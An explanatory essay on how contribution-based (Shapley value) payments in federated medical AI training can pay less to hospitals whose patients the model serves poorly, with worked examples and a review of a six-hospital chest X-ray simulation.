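# How paying hospitals for a model's accuracy can disadvantage hospitals that serve disadvantaged patients

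## Model bias, shared training and payment for contributions

A medical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's scan or record to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or fare badly. A single hospital often has too few cases to train a good model, so several hospitals may train one together, and some researchers propose paying each hospital according to how much its data improved the model. Such a model usually works better for some patients than for others. Pandl, Leiser and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, first circulated as a preprint in 2022, that if payment depends on accuracy, hospitals can therefore be paid less for serving patients for whom the model works less well. This may in turn harm those patients, for example by leaving their hospitals with worse equipment.

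Suppose six hospitals train a model together to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It detects pneumonia well in young adults but less well in people over seventy. One of the hospitals is in a town that many young people have left, and most of its patients are old. A funder offers 60 monetary units (MU), which the hospitals divide according to each one's measured contribution to the model's accuracy. The town hospital's scans improve accuracy less than the other hospitals' scans do, so it receives 7 MU, where an equal share would be 10. After some years it still has its old X-ray machine, and its doctors catch pneumonia later than doctors elsewhere do. The old machine's noisier images might also lower the hospital's next payment.

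The claim has four links:

1. A model performs unequally across patient groups.
2. Those groups concentrate in different hospitals.
3. Hospitals' income follows a number that depends on the model.
4. Lost income worsens a hospital's equipment and care.

All four links have to hold. If every hospital had the same mix of old and young patients, even a badly biased model would not cost any hospital money. The size of the loss also matters, since a shortfall of 3 MU does no harm if an MU is worth a few dollars. Pandl and colleagues tested the first and third links on simulated hospitals, built the second into the simulation by choosing each hospital's patients, and suggested the fourth as a plausible consequence.

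### Model bias and AUROC

Model bias is a difference in how well a model performs for different groups of patients. The group for which it performs better is called the favoured group, and the other is called the disfavoured group. Pandl and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that chest X-ray classifiers were worse at detecting disease in women, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

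Measuring bias requires a measure of performance, which in medical imaging is very often the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient who has the condition a higher risk score than a random patient who does not. With 4 ill and 5 healthy patients, there are 20 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and a model that orders 17 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the AUROC is 0.85 among young patients and 0.78 among old ones, the bias is 0.07, or 7 points, in favour of the young.

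The AUROC stays informative when few patients have the condition, as is usual in medicine, but it only measures how well a model ranks patients. A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more of the ill patients in one group, because the number it misses depends on the score at which the hospital raises an alarm.

Pandl and colleagues concede that some groups of patients are harder to diagnose, for instance because they have several illnesses at once. A gap in AUROC might then persist however many of their scans the model learned from. A hospital that treats these patients could lose money whether or not a shortage of scans caused the gap, but paying for more scans would help only if it did.

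### Training one model across several hospitals

Federated learning trains one shared model while patient records stay in the hospitals that hold them. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital uses its own patients' records to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. It sends the adjusted parameters (or just the changes) back to the server, which averages them into a new shared model and starts the next round. Training ends when the model stops improving.

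In the standard version, federated averaging, the new parameters are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k} w_k\, \theta^{k}_{t+1}$$

where $\theta^{k}_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that hospital $k$ sends back in round $t$ and $w_k$ for that hospital's share of all the training data. With 8,000 scans in one hospital and 1,000 in each of two others, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, object that this weighting favours the majority's patients and yields models that do poorly for smaller, less typical participants. If so, the training procedure itself can help to produce the first link.

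Most of what researchers know about such consortia comes from simulation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, reviewed 107 healthcare studies published up to May 2024 and counted 10 real deployments. More recently, Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, describe three years of work on a Nordic–Baltic network of nine institutions. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) presents another system, which was installed at five healthcare institutions. Its developers still lacked the governance approvals for end-to-end live training and ran their clinical evaluation as a simulation.

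### Why a consortium might pay its members

Taking part in shared training costs hospitals money. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that when outsiders send a training job to a hospital, the hospital pays for the computing. The hospital also has to put the system through security reviews, negotiate agreements and clean its data.

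Shared training also carries a privacy risk. The records stay at each hospital, but an attacker can sometimes work out from a model whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) note in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that such attacks are easiest against participants with small training sets, so smaller healthcare organisations run more risk. The technical defences need more computing power than many healthcare organisations have. Taking part may therefore put a small, poor hospital at more risk than a rich one, even before anyone scores its contribution.

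The other reason to pay is free riding, which means enjoying the shared model without contributing to it. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Let hospital $i$ contribute $m_i$ scans at a cost of $c_i$ each, and let everyone receive the same model, whose accuracy $a$ depends on the total. The hospital's benefit is

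$$u_i = a(m_1 + \dots + m_n) - c_i m_i$$

A hospital adds another scan only if the gain in accuracy is worth more than the scan's cost, $c_i$. Each extra scan improves accuracy less than the one before, and every hospital's gain depends on the same total, so hospitals with higher costs stop contributing first as data accumulate. In equilibrium, only the hospital with the lowest cost contributes. It supplies as many scans as it would have collected alone, so the shared model is no more accurate than the one it would have trained without the consortium.

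This result is too strong for real hospitals, because Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all participants have the same kind of cases. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) more realistically assumes that participants' data differ and that each participant cares mainly about performance on its own cases. A hospital with unusual patients cannot rely much on the others' data, because those data contain little information about its patients. It is probably the member least able to free-ride, yet a scheme designed to prevent free-riding may rate it the poorest contributor.

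Instead of paying hospitals for their contributions, Karimireddy and colleagues would give low contributors a less accurate model. In medicine that seems clearly worse because, as Taik and colleagues object, a less accurate model harms patients. A cut in payment harms them only if the fourth link holds. Taik and colleagues also doubt that extra incentives have an obvious purpose where access to a good model already makes the effort worthwhile. That seems right for some consortia, but access gives a hospital no reason to contribute if it can get the same model by contributing nothing.

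### The Shapley value

To pay by contribution, a consortium needs a contribution score that measures how much each hospital's data added to the shared model. An obvious candidate is the accuracy the model loses when that hospital leaves. Suppose hospital A alone can train a model with an AUROC of 0.80, which is 30 points above chance. Hospital B alone can reach 0.70 (20 points), and together they reach 0.86 (36 points). The model loses 16 points if A leaves and 6 if B leaves, which accounts for only 22 of the 36 points. Either hospital could have supplied the other 14, so neither gets credit for them.

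The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, repairs this by averaging over the orders in which the hospitals could have joined. A adds 30 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its value is 23. B adds 20 or 6, so its value is 13, and the two values sum to 36. For a set $D$ of $N$ hospitals the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

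Here $S$ runs over every sub-group without hospital $i$, including the empty one, and $U(S)$ is how far above chance a model trained on that sub-group's data performs. The binomial coefficient gives each sub-group size the same total weight.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) lists three conditions for an equitable score. Data that never change the model's performance get zero. Two sources that add the same amount to every subset of the other sources get the same score. If one performance measure is the sum of two others, a source's score on it is the sum of its scores on those two. The Shapley value is the only score that meets all three conditions, up to a constant multiplier, and requiring the scores to add up to the whole gain fixes the constant. By the third condition, if performance is an average over test patients, a hospital's score is the average of its contributions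 to the model's performance on each patient. Disfavoured patients therefore have little effect on the score if few of them are in the test set.

Dividing a pool of 60 MU in proportion gives A 38.3 MU and B 21.7 MU. If each had paid in 30 MU, B would lose 8.3 MU. This is arguably a fair price for a better model, since A's contribution raised B's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.86, while A gained only 6 points from B. That argument is weaker if B's patients belong to the disfavoured group, because 0.86 is an overall figure and the model may do considerably worse on them.

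The score also doesn't show why B's data added less. B may have fewer scans or careless labels, or its patients may differ from those at other hospitals. Ghorbani and Zou may have found a case of differing patients when they valued data from 22 UK health centres for predicting colon cancer. The Nottingham centre got a clearly negative score. They suspected that its population was unusual because age was the strongest predictor overall, but the people in Nottingham who developed the cancer were not detectably older than those who did not. The centres had 3,180 people in total, about 145 each on average, so chance could also explain a result like this.

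Exact values become impractical to compute as more hospitals join, because every sub-group of hospitals would need its own model. Six hospitals form 63 sub-groups, and twenty form more than a million. In practice, researchers train the full consortium's model once and estimate how well the smaller groups' models would have performed, so a hospital's pay would be based on an estimate.

### Two kinds of fairness and two kinds of disadvantage

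The literature uses "fairness" for two different things. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) defines contribution fairness as rewarding participants, here the hospitals, in line with what each contributed. It defines group fairness as equity between demographic groups, here groups of patients, with no bias in the model's performance against any of them. The 23 to 13 split above satisfies contribution fairness however badly the model serves B's patients. An equal split would violate contribution fairness at A's expense and would not directly help B's patients.

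Taik and colleagues warn that contribution-based rewards may punish institutions that serve minority populations, because data unlike the majority's receive low scores even when reported honestly. Their warning is based on how the scores work, and there is little experimental evidence behind it. Of the 26 papers on contribution-based fairness that they examined, only one ran experiments on data relevant to the application it named. Dividing rewards fairly between contributors also doesn't guarantee that each one benefits from joining. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows that payments based on the Shapley value can leave a participant worse off than training alone when participants' data differ, even if its data help the others.

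"Disadvantaged" is also ambiguous. Pandl and colleagues use the word for patients for whom their model performed worse, who in their experiment were men and older patients. In the ordinary sense, disadvantaged patients are people who are worse off socially or economically, through poverty, poor insurance or racial discrimination. The two groups can coincide, as they seem to have done for the Medicaid patients in the earlier X-ray research, but they don't have to. A finding that hospitals earn less when the model performs worse for their patients therefore applies to safety-net hospitals, which treat a large share of socially or economically disadvantaged patients, only if the model also performs worse for those patients. Pandl and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on income or insurance.

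### Two routes from a model to a payment

The payments discussed so far reward hospitals for improving a model. Insurers and governments can also use a model's predictions to calculate a hospital's income, even if the hospital contributed no data. Pay-for-performance schemes, which raise or cut income according to measured quality, usually rely on risk adjustment, in which a statistical model predicts how many deaths or readmissions to expect among a hospital's patients and the payer compares the actual number with the prediction. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, sets some of its hospital penalties this way.

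A contribution score based on AUROC depends on how well the model ranks patients, whereas a penalty depends on how accurately it predicts the number of readmissions. For example, a hospital might give average care to 1,000 heart patients, many of them poor, and see 230 return within a month. If the model has no information about housing or money and predicts 200, the payer records 15 percent more readmissions than expected. The model could produce this penalty even if its AUROC were the same for rich and poor patients. If it predicted 260 instead, the hospital would look better than it is.

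## What theory predicts about who is paid less

When payments follow a contribution score, the properties of the Shapley value largely predict which hospitals will earn less. The argument is easiest to follow when the performance measure $U$ is accuracy, the share of test patients for whom the model gives the right answer.

### The score as an average over patient groups

Accuracy on a whole test set is the average of the accuracies in its patient groups, weighted by the size of each group. Let group $g$ make up a share $w_g$ of the test set, and let $U_g(S)$ be the number of percentage points by which data from a set of hospitals $S$ lift accuracy in that group. Then

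$$U(S) = \sum_g w_g\, U_g(S)$$

Because Shapley values add up across performance measures, a hospital's score splits in the same way:

$$\phi_i = \sum_g w_g\, \phi_i^{\,g}$$

Here $\phi_i^{\,g}$ is hospital $i$'s Shapley value for accuracy in group $g$ alone.

Suppose 80 percent of the patients in the test set are from group A and 20 percent are from group B. Hospitals 1 and 2 treat only A patients. Scans from either one alone raise accuracy on A by 30 points, and scans from both raise it by 34. Hospital 3 treats only B patients, and its scans raise accuracy on B by 20 points. Scans from one group don't improve accuracy on the other. Hospital 1 adds 30 points on A if it joins before hospital 2 and 4 points if it joins after, so its value on A is the average, 17 points.

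| Hospital | Value on A | Value on B | Score, 80/20 test set | Score, equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 0 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

Hospital 3 does more for its own patients' group than hospital 1 or 2 does for theirs (20 points against 17), because no other hospital could have supplied those points. With the 80/20 test set it would still get only 7.7 MU out of a pool of 60, while the others get 26.2 MU each. With equal group weights it would get 22.2 MU and the others 18.9. No scan has changed between the two cases, so whoever assembles the test set largely decides who gets the money. (Reweighting the groups is one possible remedy for bias in payments.)

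The choice of performance measure matters in a similar way. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored participants on how much they helped a model tolerate noisy data, resist manipulated inputs and treat demographic groups alike. The three scores were largely independent, and no participant scored best on all three.

The assumption of no transfer is too strong for most medical images, since young and old lungs have a lot in common. Suppose that scans from hospital 1 or 2 can raise accuracy on B by 12 points without hospital 3, and that the total gain is still 20 points once hospital 3 joins. Hospital 3 then adds 20 points if it joins first and 8 otherwise. Its value on B drops from 20 to 12 and its score from 4 to 2.4, although accuracy for B patients is the same as before. Transfer in the other direction, from hospital 3's scans to accuracy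 on A, would help hospital 3 a lot, because each point it adds on A counts four times as much as a point on B.

### Why AUROC does not split by group

The AUROC compares pairs of patients who may come from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, wrote it as a weighted sum of terms for each combination of groups:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p_a\, q_b \,\Pr(\text{an ill patient from } a \text{ ranks above a healthy patient from } b)$$

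where $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the ill patients and $q_b$ is group $b$'s share of the healthy ones. If group B makes up 20 percent of both, pairs within A have a weight of 0.64, pairs within B only 0.04, and mixed pairs the remaining 0.32. Linearity still holds, so a hospital's score is a weighted average of its values on these kinds of pairs. But nearly a third of the score belongs to neither group alone, and how well the model tells ill B patients from healthy B patients counts for only 4 percent.

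Comparing each group's own AUROC can miss a difference that appears in mixed pairs, which contain one person from each group. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from the Framingham heart study to predict coronary disease within ten years. Its AUROC was 0.768 among both women and men, so bias measured as the difference between the two would be zero. Yet the model ranked a man who developed the disease above a woman who did not in 79.5 percent of such pairs, and a woman who developed it above a man who did not in only 73.7 percent.

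This probably affects payment too. A hospital could be paid for data that helps the model place one group's risk scores correctly relative to the other's, even if the data doesn't improve diagnosis within either group. The three-hospital calculation is therefore exact for accuracy but only a rough guide to AUROC, which medical consortia would probably use.

### Scarcity

Hospitals with interchangeable data split the credit for it, which can favor a hospital whose patients are rare in the consortium. Taik and colleagues leave this out when they warn that contribution scores may punish institutions with minority patients. If ten hospitals instead of two treated A patients, and their interchangeable data together still raised accuracy on A by 34 points, each would be worth 3.4 points on A, or 2.72 after weighting. Hospital 3 would still be worth 4, so it would earn the most in the consortium,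 despite the small share of B patients in the test set.

More generally, if $n_g$ interchangeable hospitals treat group $g$ and together lift its accuracy by $G_g$ points, each of them scores

$$\frac{w_g\, G_g}{n_g}$$

as long as there is no transfer. Hospital 3 out-earns the A hospitals once there are seven or more of them. But the same crowding hurts B hospitals if B patients go to many small clinics instead of one hospital. Four clinics that share the 20 points would score 1 each.

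The effects of scarcity and test share cancel out if each group's share of the hospitals equals its share of the patients. With eight A hospitals, two B hospitals and the same 80/20 test set, each A hospital scores 3.4 and each B hospital scores 2, the same ratio as the two groups' gains in accuracy (34 to 20). So in this case the inequality between patients becomes an equal inequality between hospitals, as Pandl and colleagues claim.

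Who is paid less also depends on whether one counts income per hospital or per patient. If the test set mirrors the patients, hospital 3 treats 20 percent of them and each of the ten A hospitals treats 8 percent. Hospital 3's score of 4 is then 0.2 for each percent of patients, against 0.34 at the A hospitals. In this simple model, the score per patient depends only on $G_g$, however scarce the hospital is. Income per hospital seems the right measure for the costs of joining a consortium, such as security reviews, which don't grow much with size. For X-ray machines and staff, income per patient matters more, and scarcity doesn't raise hospital 3's income per patient.

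*Is Shapley Value fair?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines Shapley values that a server calculates in each round of federated training. It focuses on "Mavericks", participants who own all or most of the data on some class, such as a clinic that specialises in AIDS. Early in training, a Maverick's updates differ from the other participants' and receive a low score. Its score later rises to about the same level as theirs, which is still low for the amount of data it holds.

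Whether this is unfair depends on the standard used. Under the one Huang and colleagues chose, a participant with half the data should get half the credit, but the Shapley value doesn't aim at that, since extra data bring diminishing returns. The Mavericks in their study also own a disease category, which is not quite the same as a patient group. The low early scores are a more serious problem because they could cost a hospital money even when its data are essential to the final model. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) addresses this by scoring each class separately and giving more weight to rare classes on which the model does badly. In a test on handwritten digits, with 48 ordinary participants and 2 Mavericks, this method gave Mavericks higher rewards than every method it was compared with.

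A scarcity premium also depends on how accurately the consortium estimates the Shapley value. In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) divided 224,316 chest X-rays among 100 simulated hospitals and designated some as "heroes", their term for participants with rare and valuable data. They measured how well each scoring method separated heroes from other honest hospitals, again as an AUROC. An estimate that sampled 10,000 joining orders reached 0.995 but took over five hours, while a faster approximation reached 0.795 in about five minutes. Trimmed Mean, a defence against sabotage that discards extreme updates, reached 0.355, which is worse than guessing, because it ranked heroes below other honest hospitals more often than above them.

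Cheng and colleagues' own method reached 0.988 in 14 seconds. Unlike the plain Shapley value, part of it divides a group's reward according to how well each hospital's update points towards lower error on a validation set. Small differences in this alignment produce very large differences in pay, and a hospital with zero or negative alignment gets nothing. This is safe only if the validation set represents all patients. If it contains few B patients, a hospital whose scans pull the model away from what suits the majority might be mistaken for one trying to sabotage the model.

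Some estimates of a hospital's contribution also depend partly on luck. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* that a common version of the score gives a participant zero credit for every round in which the server did not select it. Two hospitals with identical data can therefore earn quite different amounts. A consortium of six hospitals can avoid this by including every hospital in every round, but a network of hundreds may not be able to.

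### What a hospital can change

What a hospital can do about a low score depends on the cause, which may be hard cases, wrong labels, an old scanner or too few scans.

The case for an accuracy reward is strongest when the problem is wrong labels. When Ghorbani and Zou sorted training data by Shapley value, mislabelled examples were among the least valuable. A hospital can correct its labels, although Pandl and colleagues note that this takes medical experts, who are scarce and expensive. They also expect one hospital's errors to do little damage to a shared model, so without a payment the hospital has little reason to fix them.

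Rereading scans won't remove every error. Pandl and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may cluster in particular patient groups, for instance through misdiagnosis. Undertesting, which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) treats as a source of label bias, is a related problem because a patient who never had the test may be recorded as healthy. A hospital can order more tests in future but cannot go back and test last year's patients. If the errors are in the test set used to evaluate the model, even a perfect model would appear to do badly on the affected patients, whatever the hospital does to its own training data.

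Ghorbani and Zou added noise to a tenth of their training images, and the noisier those images were, the less they were worth relative to clean ones. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, use hospitals with different equipment budgets as their example of why participants' data differ in quality. A low payment could then leave a poor hospital unable to afford a better scanner, which would keep its later payments low, as with the town hospital and its old X-ray machine. Pandl and colleagues warn that a hospital could also lose out merely because its scanner is of a different type from all the others. In principle, a hospital that buys the only modern machine in the consortium might be worse off, at least until the others buy similar ones.

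A hospital with few scans can label old ones or spend more on collecting new ones, but its number of patients limits how many it can collect. It can't change how hard its cases are except by turning patients away. Paying a hospital less because its cases are hard therefore only moves money to hospitals with easier patients. The same is true when a hospital's score is low because group B makes up a small share of the test set.

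A hospital could also raise its score without doing any good, simply by withholding data. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the least valuable training data could make a model more accurate overall. A hospital with both A and B patients might therefore earn more by leaving out some of its B scans, if those scans make the model slightly worse on A. The shared model would then probably become more biased against B.

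### Paying with the model itself

Other researchers share Karimireddy and colleagues' idea of giving low contributors a weaker model instead of less money. Adamek and Schulze Darup (2024), in *Privacy-preserving gradient-based fair federated learning*, describe one such scheme, on which they build an encrypted version. In each round:

1. Every participant sends the server its changes to the model's parameters, scaled so that all these updates have the same overall size.
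2. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with a higher reputation.
3. It compares each update with the average and raises the reputation of participants whose updates point in a similar direction.
4. The participant with the highest reputation receives the whole shared update. One with 40 percent of that reputation receives the largest 40 percent of the entries and fills the rest with its own.

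Similarity is a poor stand-in for contribution when hospitals' patients differ. Suppose the three hospitals from the earlier example start with equal reputations. Hospitals 1 and 2 send identical updates, while hospital 3's update changes entirely different parameters. The similarity to the average is 0.89 for hospitals 1 and 2 and 0.45 for hospital 3. If reputation depended only on the latest round, hospital 3 would receive half of the shared update. It would also have less weight in the next average, so its share would fall to a quarter, then an eighth. Giving past rounds more weight slows this decline but doesn't stop it. With ten A hospitals instead of two, hospital 3 would start at a tenth, so the scarcity that raised its Shapley value lowers its reward here.

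Cheng and colleagues make the complementary objection that a method based on similarity may richly reward a participant whose data are redundant. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise warns that, in a scheme that hands out reduced versions of the model, good data may remain underrepresented if their distribution doesn't match the rest. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) still uses similarity, weighting participants partly by how closely their data's representations align with the shared model's.

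These schemes can affect care without changing a hospital's budget. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients with pneumonia a year and its weaker model detects 80 percent of them instead of 86, the model misses 60 more people. In the example without transfer, hospital 3 loses nothing, because it keeps its own updates and the other hospitals' updates would not have helped its patients. But B patients who go to hospital 1 or 2 are worse off, because the model there now draws very little on hospital 3's data. With transfer, hospital 3's own patients are worse off too.

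Defenders of model rewards raise practical objections to paying participants money. Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, argue that doing so requires an ample budget and a clear rate for converting contributions into dollars. They add that participants whose reward doesn't match their contribution may drop out, which makes the model worse. Lin and colleagues ask who would provide the money. They also object that payments after training come late and in amounts nobody knows in advance, so it is hard to persuade anyone to join. Adamek and Schulze Darup consider monetary payments unrealistic between organisations that want to keep a competitive advantage over each other.

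The competition argument fits the industrial companies that Adamek and Schulze Darup have in mind better than it fits hospitals. Two private hospitals in one city may well compete, but a patient in the weaker one has done nothing to deserve a worse diagnosis. The objections about budgets and timing apply equally to hospitals. They give reason to doubt that large cash payments will become common, but they hardly show that a weaker model is an acceptable substitute.

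Lin and colleagues saw that rewarding participants with models can widen the gap between them, because those with better data receive better models and the poorer ones lose interest in taking part. They therefore let low contributors catch up over time. Everyone receives the same model at first, until a statistical test indicates that the contribution scores have settled. From then on, the server picks some participants in each round to receive the latest version, and higher contributors are more likely to be picked. A participant with a 50 percent chance receives it every second round on average, and one with a 10 percent chance every tenth. A single coefficient sets how far the chances differ. As long as nobody waits too long, all participants end up with equally good models, though high contributors get them sooner.

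The method did well in a test with 30 participants and images of colorectal tissue. Accuracy averaged over the course of training was 30.2 percent for the typical participant and 29.8 percent for the worst-off. When participants trained alone, they averaged 20.2 percent and the worst-off reached 13.1 percent. An earlier scheme that also rewarded participants with model updates averaged 15.4 percent, so the typical participant would have done better training alone.

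Lin and colleagues divided the images in this test at random, then created the low contributors by adding noise to their images. The low contributors had worse images of the same kind of patients, so the test doesn't show how a hospital with different patients would fare. Catching up also takes time, during which the slower hospital treats people with an older model. Once hospital 3 has caught up, it has the same shared model as everyone else, with whatever gap remains between A and B patients.

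## Experiments that score hospitals by their contribution to accuracy

The simulation in *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning* is the most direct test of whether accuracy rewards pay less to hospitals with disfavoured patients. Pandl and colleagues divided real chest X-rays among six simulated hospitals, trained one shared model and calculated what each hospital would have earned. Hospitals with disfavoured patients mostly earned less when patients were grouped by age, but the only clear difference in pay when they were grouped by sex was that these hospitals earned more.

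### Six simulated hospitals

The X-rays came from three research collections: NIH ChestX-ray8 (112,120 scans), CheXpert (223,414) and MIMIC-CXR (377,095). Pandl and colleagues set aside a fifth of each collection for testing and made two simulated hospitals out of the rest. The model had to recognise seven conditions, including pneumonia, collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, and an eighth label marked scans with no finding. Where the label for a condition was uncertain or missing, the researchers treated the condition as absent.

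They divided each collection's patients between its two hospitals in four ways. In the "as is" split, both hospitals had the same mix of women and men as the whole collection. In the 50/50 split, half of each hospital's scans came from women. In the 75/25 split, three quarters of the scans at one hospital came from women, and a quarter at the other. In the 100/0 split, one hospital had only women and the other only men. Four more splits followed the same pattern by age, with the youngest 30 percent and the oldest 30 percent of each collection as the two groups.

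The age groups differed between collections. In the NIH collection, "young" meant up to about 38 and "old" meant from about 57. In the other two, "young" meant up to 52 and "old" meant from 71. A 60-year-old would therefore have been in the old group at an NIH hospital and in neither group elsewhere.

Every hospital had 35,000 scans in the splits by sex and 26,000 in the splits by age, so differences in size could not affect the scores. The shared model was DenseNet-121, a neural network for images that had already been trained on ordinary photographs. The hospitals trained it further by federated averaging until ten rounds passed without improvement on their validation scans. Pandl and colleagues ran each experiment 40 times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

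The model had an overall AUROC of about 0.81 to 0.82. It did better for women than for men and better for young patients than for old ones, but in the "as is" splits the age bias was about seven times the sex bias. Pandl and colleagues report payments for low bias, which shrink as bias grows, and these imply gaps of roughly 5 AUROC points by age and 0.2 points by sex in the 100/0 splits. (These gaps are approximate at best, because the corresponding payments for the "as is" split add up to more than the pool.) The splits by age are the better test of the claim, because there was hardly any sex bias to cause a difference in income.

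Which patients count as disfavoured also depends on the measure. Pandl and colleagues cite an earlier study of these collections that compared sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom a model flags. It found a bias in favour of men for four of seven diseases and in favour of older patients for five of seven. Pandl and colleagues caution that these results are not directly comparable with their own, partly because the earlier study used no federated training. Still, a hospital with mostly older patients could be serving a group that is disfavoured by AUROC but favoured by sensitivity.

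### How they estimated each hospital's contribution

Exact Shapley values for eight splits and 40 runs would have required about 20,000 separately trained models. Pandl and colleagues instead used a shortcut called SaFE, which Kumar, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Efficient Data Valuation in Healthcare Federated Learning using Ensembling*, designed for consortia of medical institutions. It works as follows:

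1. All six hospitals train the shared network in the usual way.
2. Each hospital runs its scans through the finished network and saves the output of the last layer, or of a layer near it. This gives a list of numbers, called features, for every scan.
3. Each hospital fits a logistic regression to its own patients. This is a simple formula that weights the features to estimate how likely each condition is.
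4. The hospitals send their regressions to the server, which records what each one predicts for the test patients.
5. For any sub-group of hospitals, the server adds up the members' predictions and calculates the AUROC of the sums.
6. It enters the results for all 63 sub-groups into the Shapley formula.

Suppose hospital A's regression gives an ill patient a score of 0.4 and a healthy patient 0.5, while hospital B's gives them 0.8 and 0.3. A's regression alone wrongly ranks the healthy patient higher. Adding the two hospitals' scores gives the ill patient 1.2 and the healthy patient 0.8, which ranks them correctly, so B gets credit for the improvement.

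Adding predictions is much faster than training networks. Pandl and colleagues evaluated all 63 sub-groups in 4.56 seconds. But the time doubles with each extra hospital. They estimate about 21 hours for 20 hospitals, which they consider feasible, and cite Kumar and colleagues for the view that 30 hospitals could be manageable. At the speed of Pandl and colleagues' program, however, 30 hospitals would take almost two and a half years, so a consortium of that size would need much faster software or a different method.

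The shortcut could undervalue hospitals with unusual patients, because every regression uses features that the network learned from all six hospitals, even when the server is estimating what one hospital could have done alone. If only one hospital treats very old people, and the network learns from its scans to tell old scars from pneumonia, the other hospitals' regressions can use this distinction too. Sub-groups without that hospital then appear to perform better than they would have without its scans, which shrinks its measured contribution.

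Kumar and colleagues found that their estimates were close to exact Shapley values and better than earlier approximations, which suggests that the error is often small. Pandl and colleagues relied on this finding and did not compare estimated and exact values for their own hospitals. That comparison would be worth making for the 100/0 splits, where the error is probably largest.

### Who earned less

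The pay rule is simple. An AUROC can exceed chance by at most 0.5, and a hospital with Shapley value $\phi_i$ receives

$$R_i = \frac{\phi_i}{0.5} \times 60\ \text{MU}$$

Each AUROC point that a hospital adds is therefore worth 1.2 MU. A model with an AUROC of 0.816 earns the six hospitals 38 MU in total, and the other 22 MU go back to whoever supplied the pool. Pandl and colleagues chose this rule so that nobody pays a large sum for a model that is barely better than guessing. They also describe always paying out the whole pool, which would raise all six payments by the same percentage.

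In the 100/0 splits, where each hospital treats only one group, their Shapley values lead to these payments in MU:

| Collection | Women only | Men only | Young only | Old only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 3.97 | 5.73 | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| CheXpert | 7.12 | 6.95 | 6.92 | 6.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 7.18 | 7.00 | 7.58 | 7.03 |
| Total | 18.27 | 19.68 | 19.08 | 18.29 |

In the comparisons by age, the hospital with young patients earned significantly more in two of the three pairs. The differences were small, at 4 percent in CheXpert and 8 percent in MIMIC-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR, the gap also grew as the hospitals' patients became more separated by age. It was almost zero in the "as is" and 50/50 splits, 0.29 MU in the 75/25 split and 0.55 MU in the 100/0 split. This pattern makes it fairly likely that the patients' age caused the gap.

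The two NIH hospitals earned almost the same. This may be because the NIH collection's old patients were not very old, though Pandl and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The results by sex give the claim little support. The model favoured women, so if the claim were right, the women's hospitals should have earned more than the men's. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR they earned slightly more, but neither difference was significant. The only significant difference was in the NIH pair, where the women's hospital earned 31 percent less than the men's. Because of this gap, the three women's hospitals earned less in total than the three men's hospitals.

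Part of the NIH gap may be unrelated to sex. In the "as is" and 50/50 splits, where both NIH hospitals had the same mix of patients, the first earned about 0.57 MU less than the second. That difference was not significant, but it went in the same direction both times. Subtracting it from the 1.8 MU gap in the 100/0 split leaves about 1.2 MU.

A hospital can treat favoured patients and still earn less, because model bias depends on how well the finished model works for a group, whereas pay depends on how much one hospital's scans improved the model. If the model can already learn most of what it needs about women's lungs from other hospitals' scans, a women's hospital can have excellent predictions and a low score. Pandl and colleagues conclude that hospitals with mostly favoured patients contribute and earn more "in many cases", which is fair, since this holds in four of the six pairs. Their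 further claim that hospitals with advantaged patients receive higher rewards is too general, because two significant differences support it and one contradicts it.

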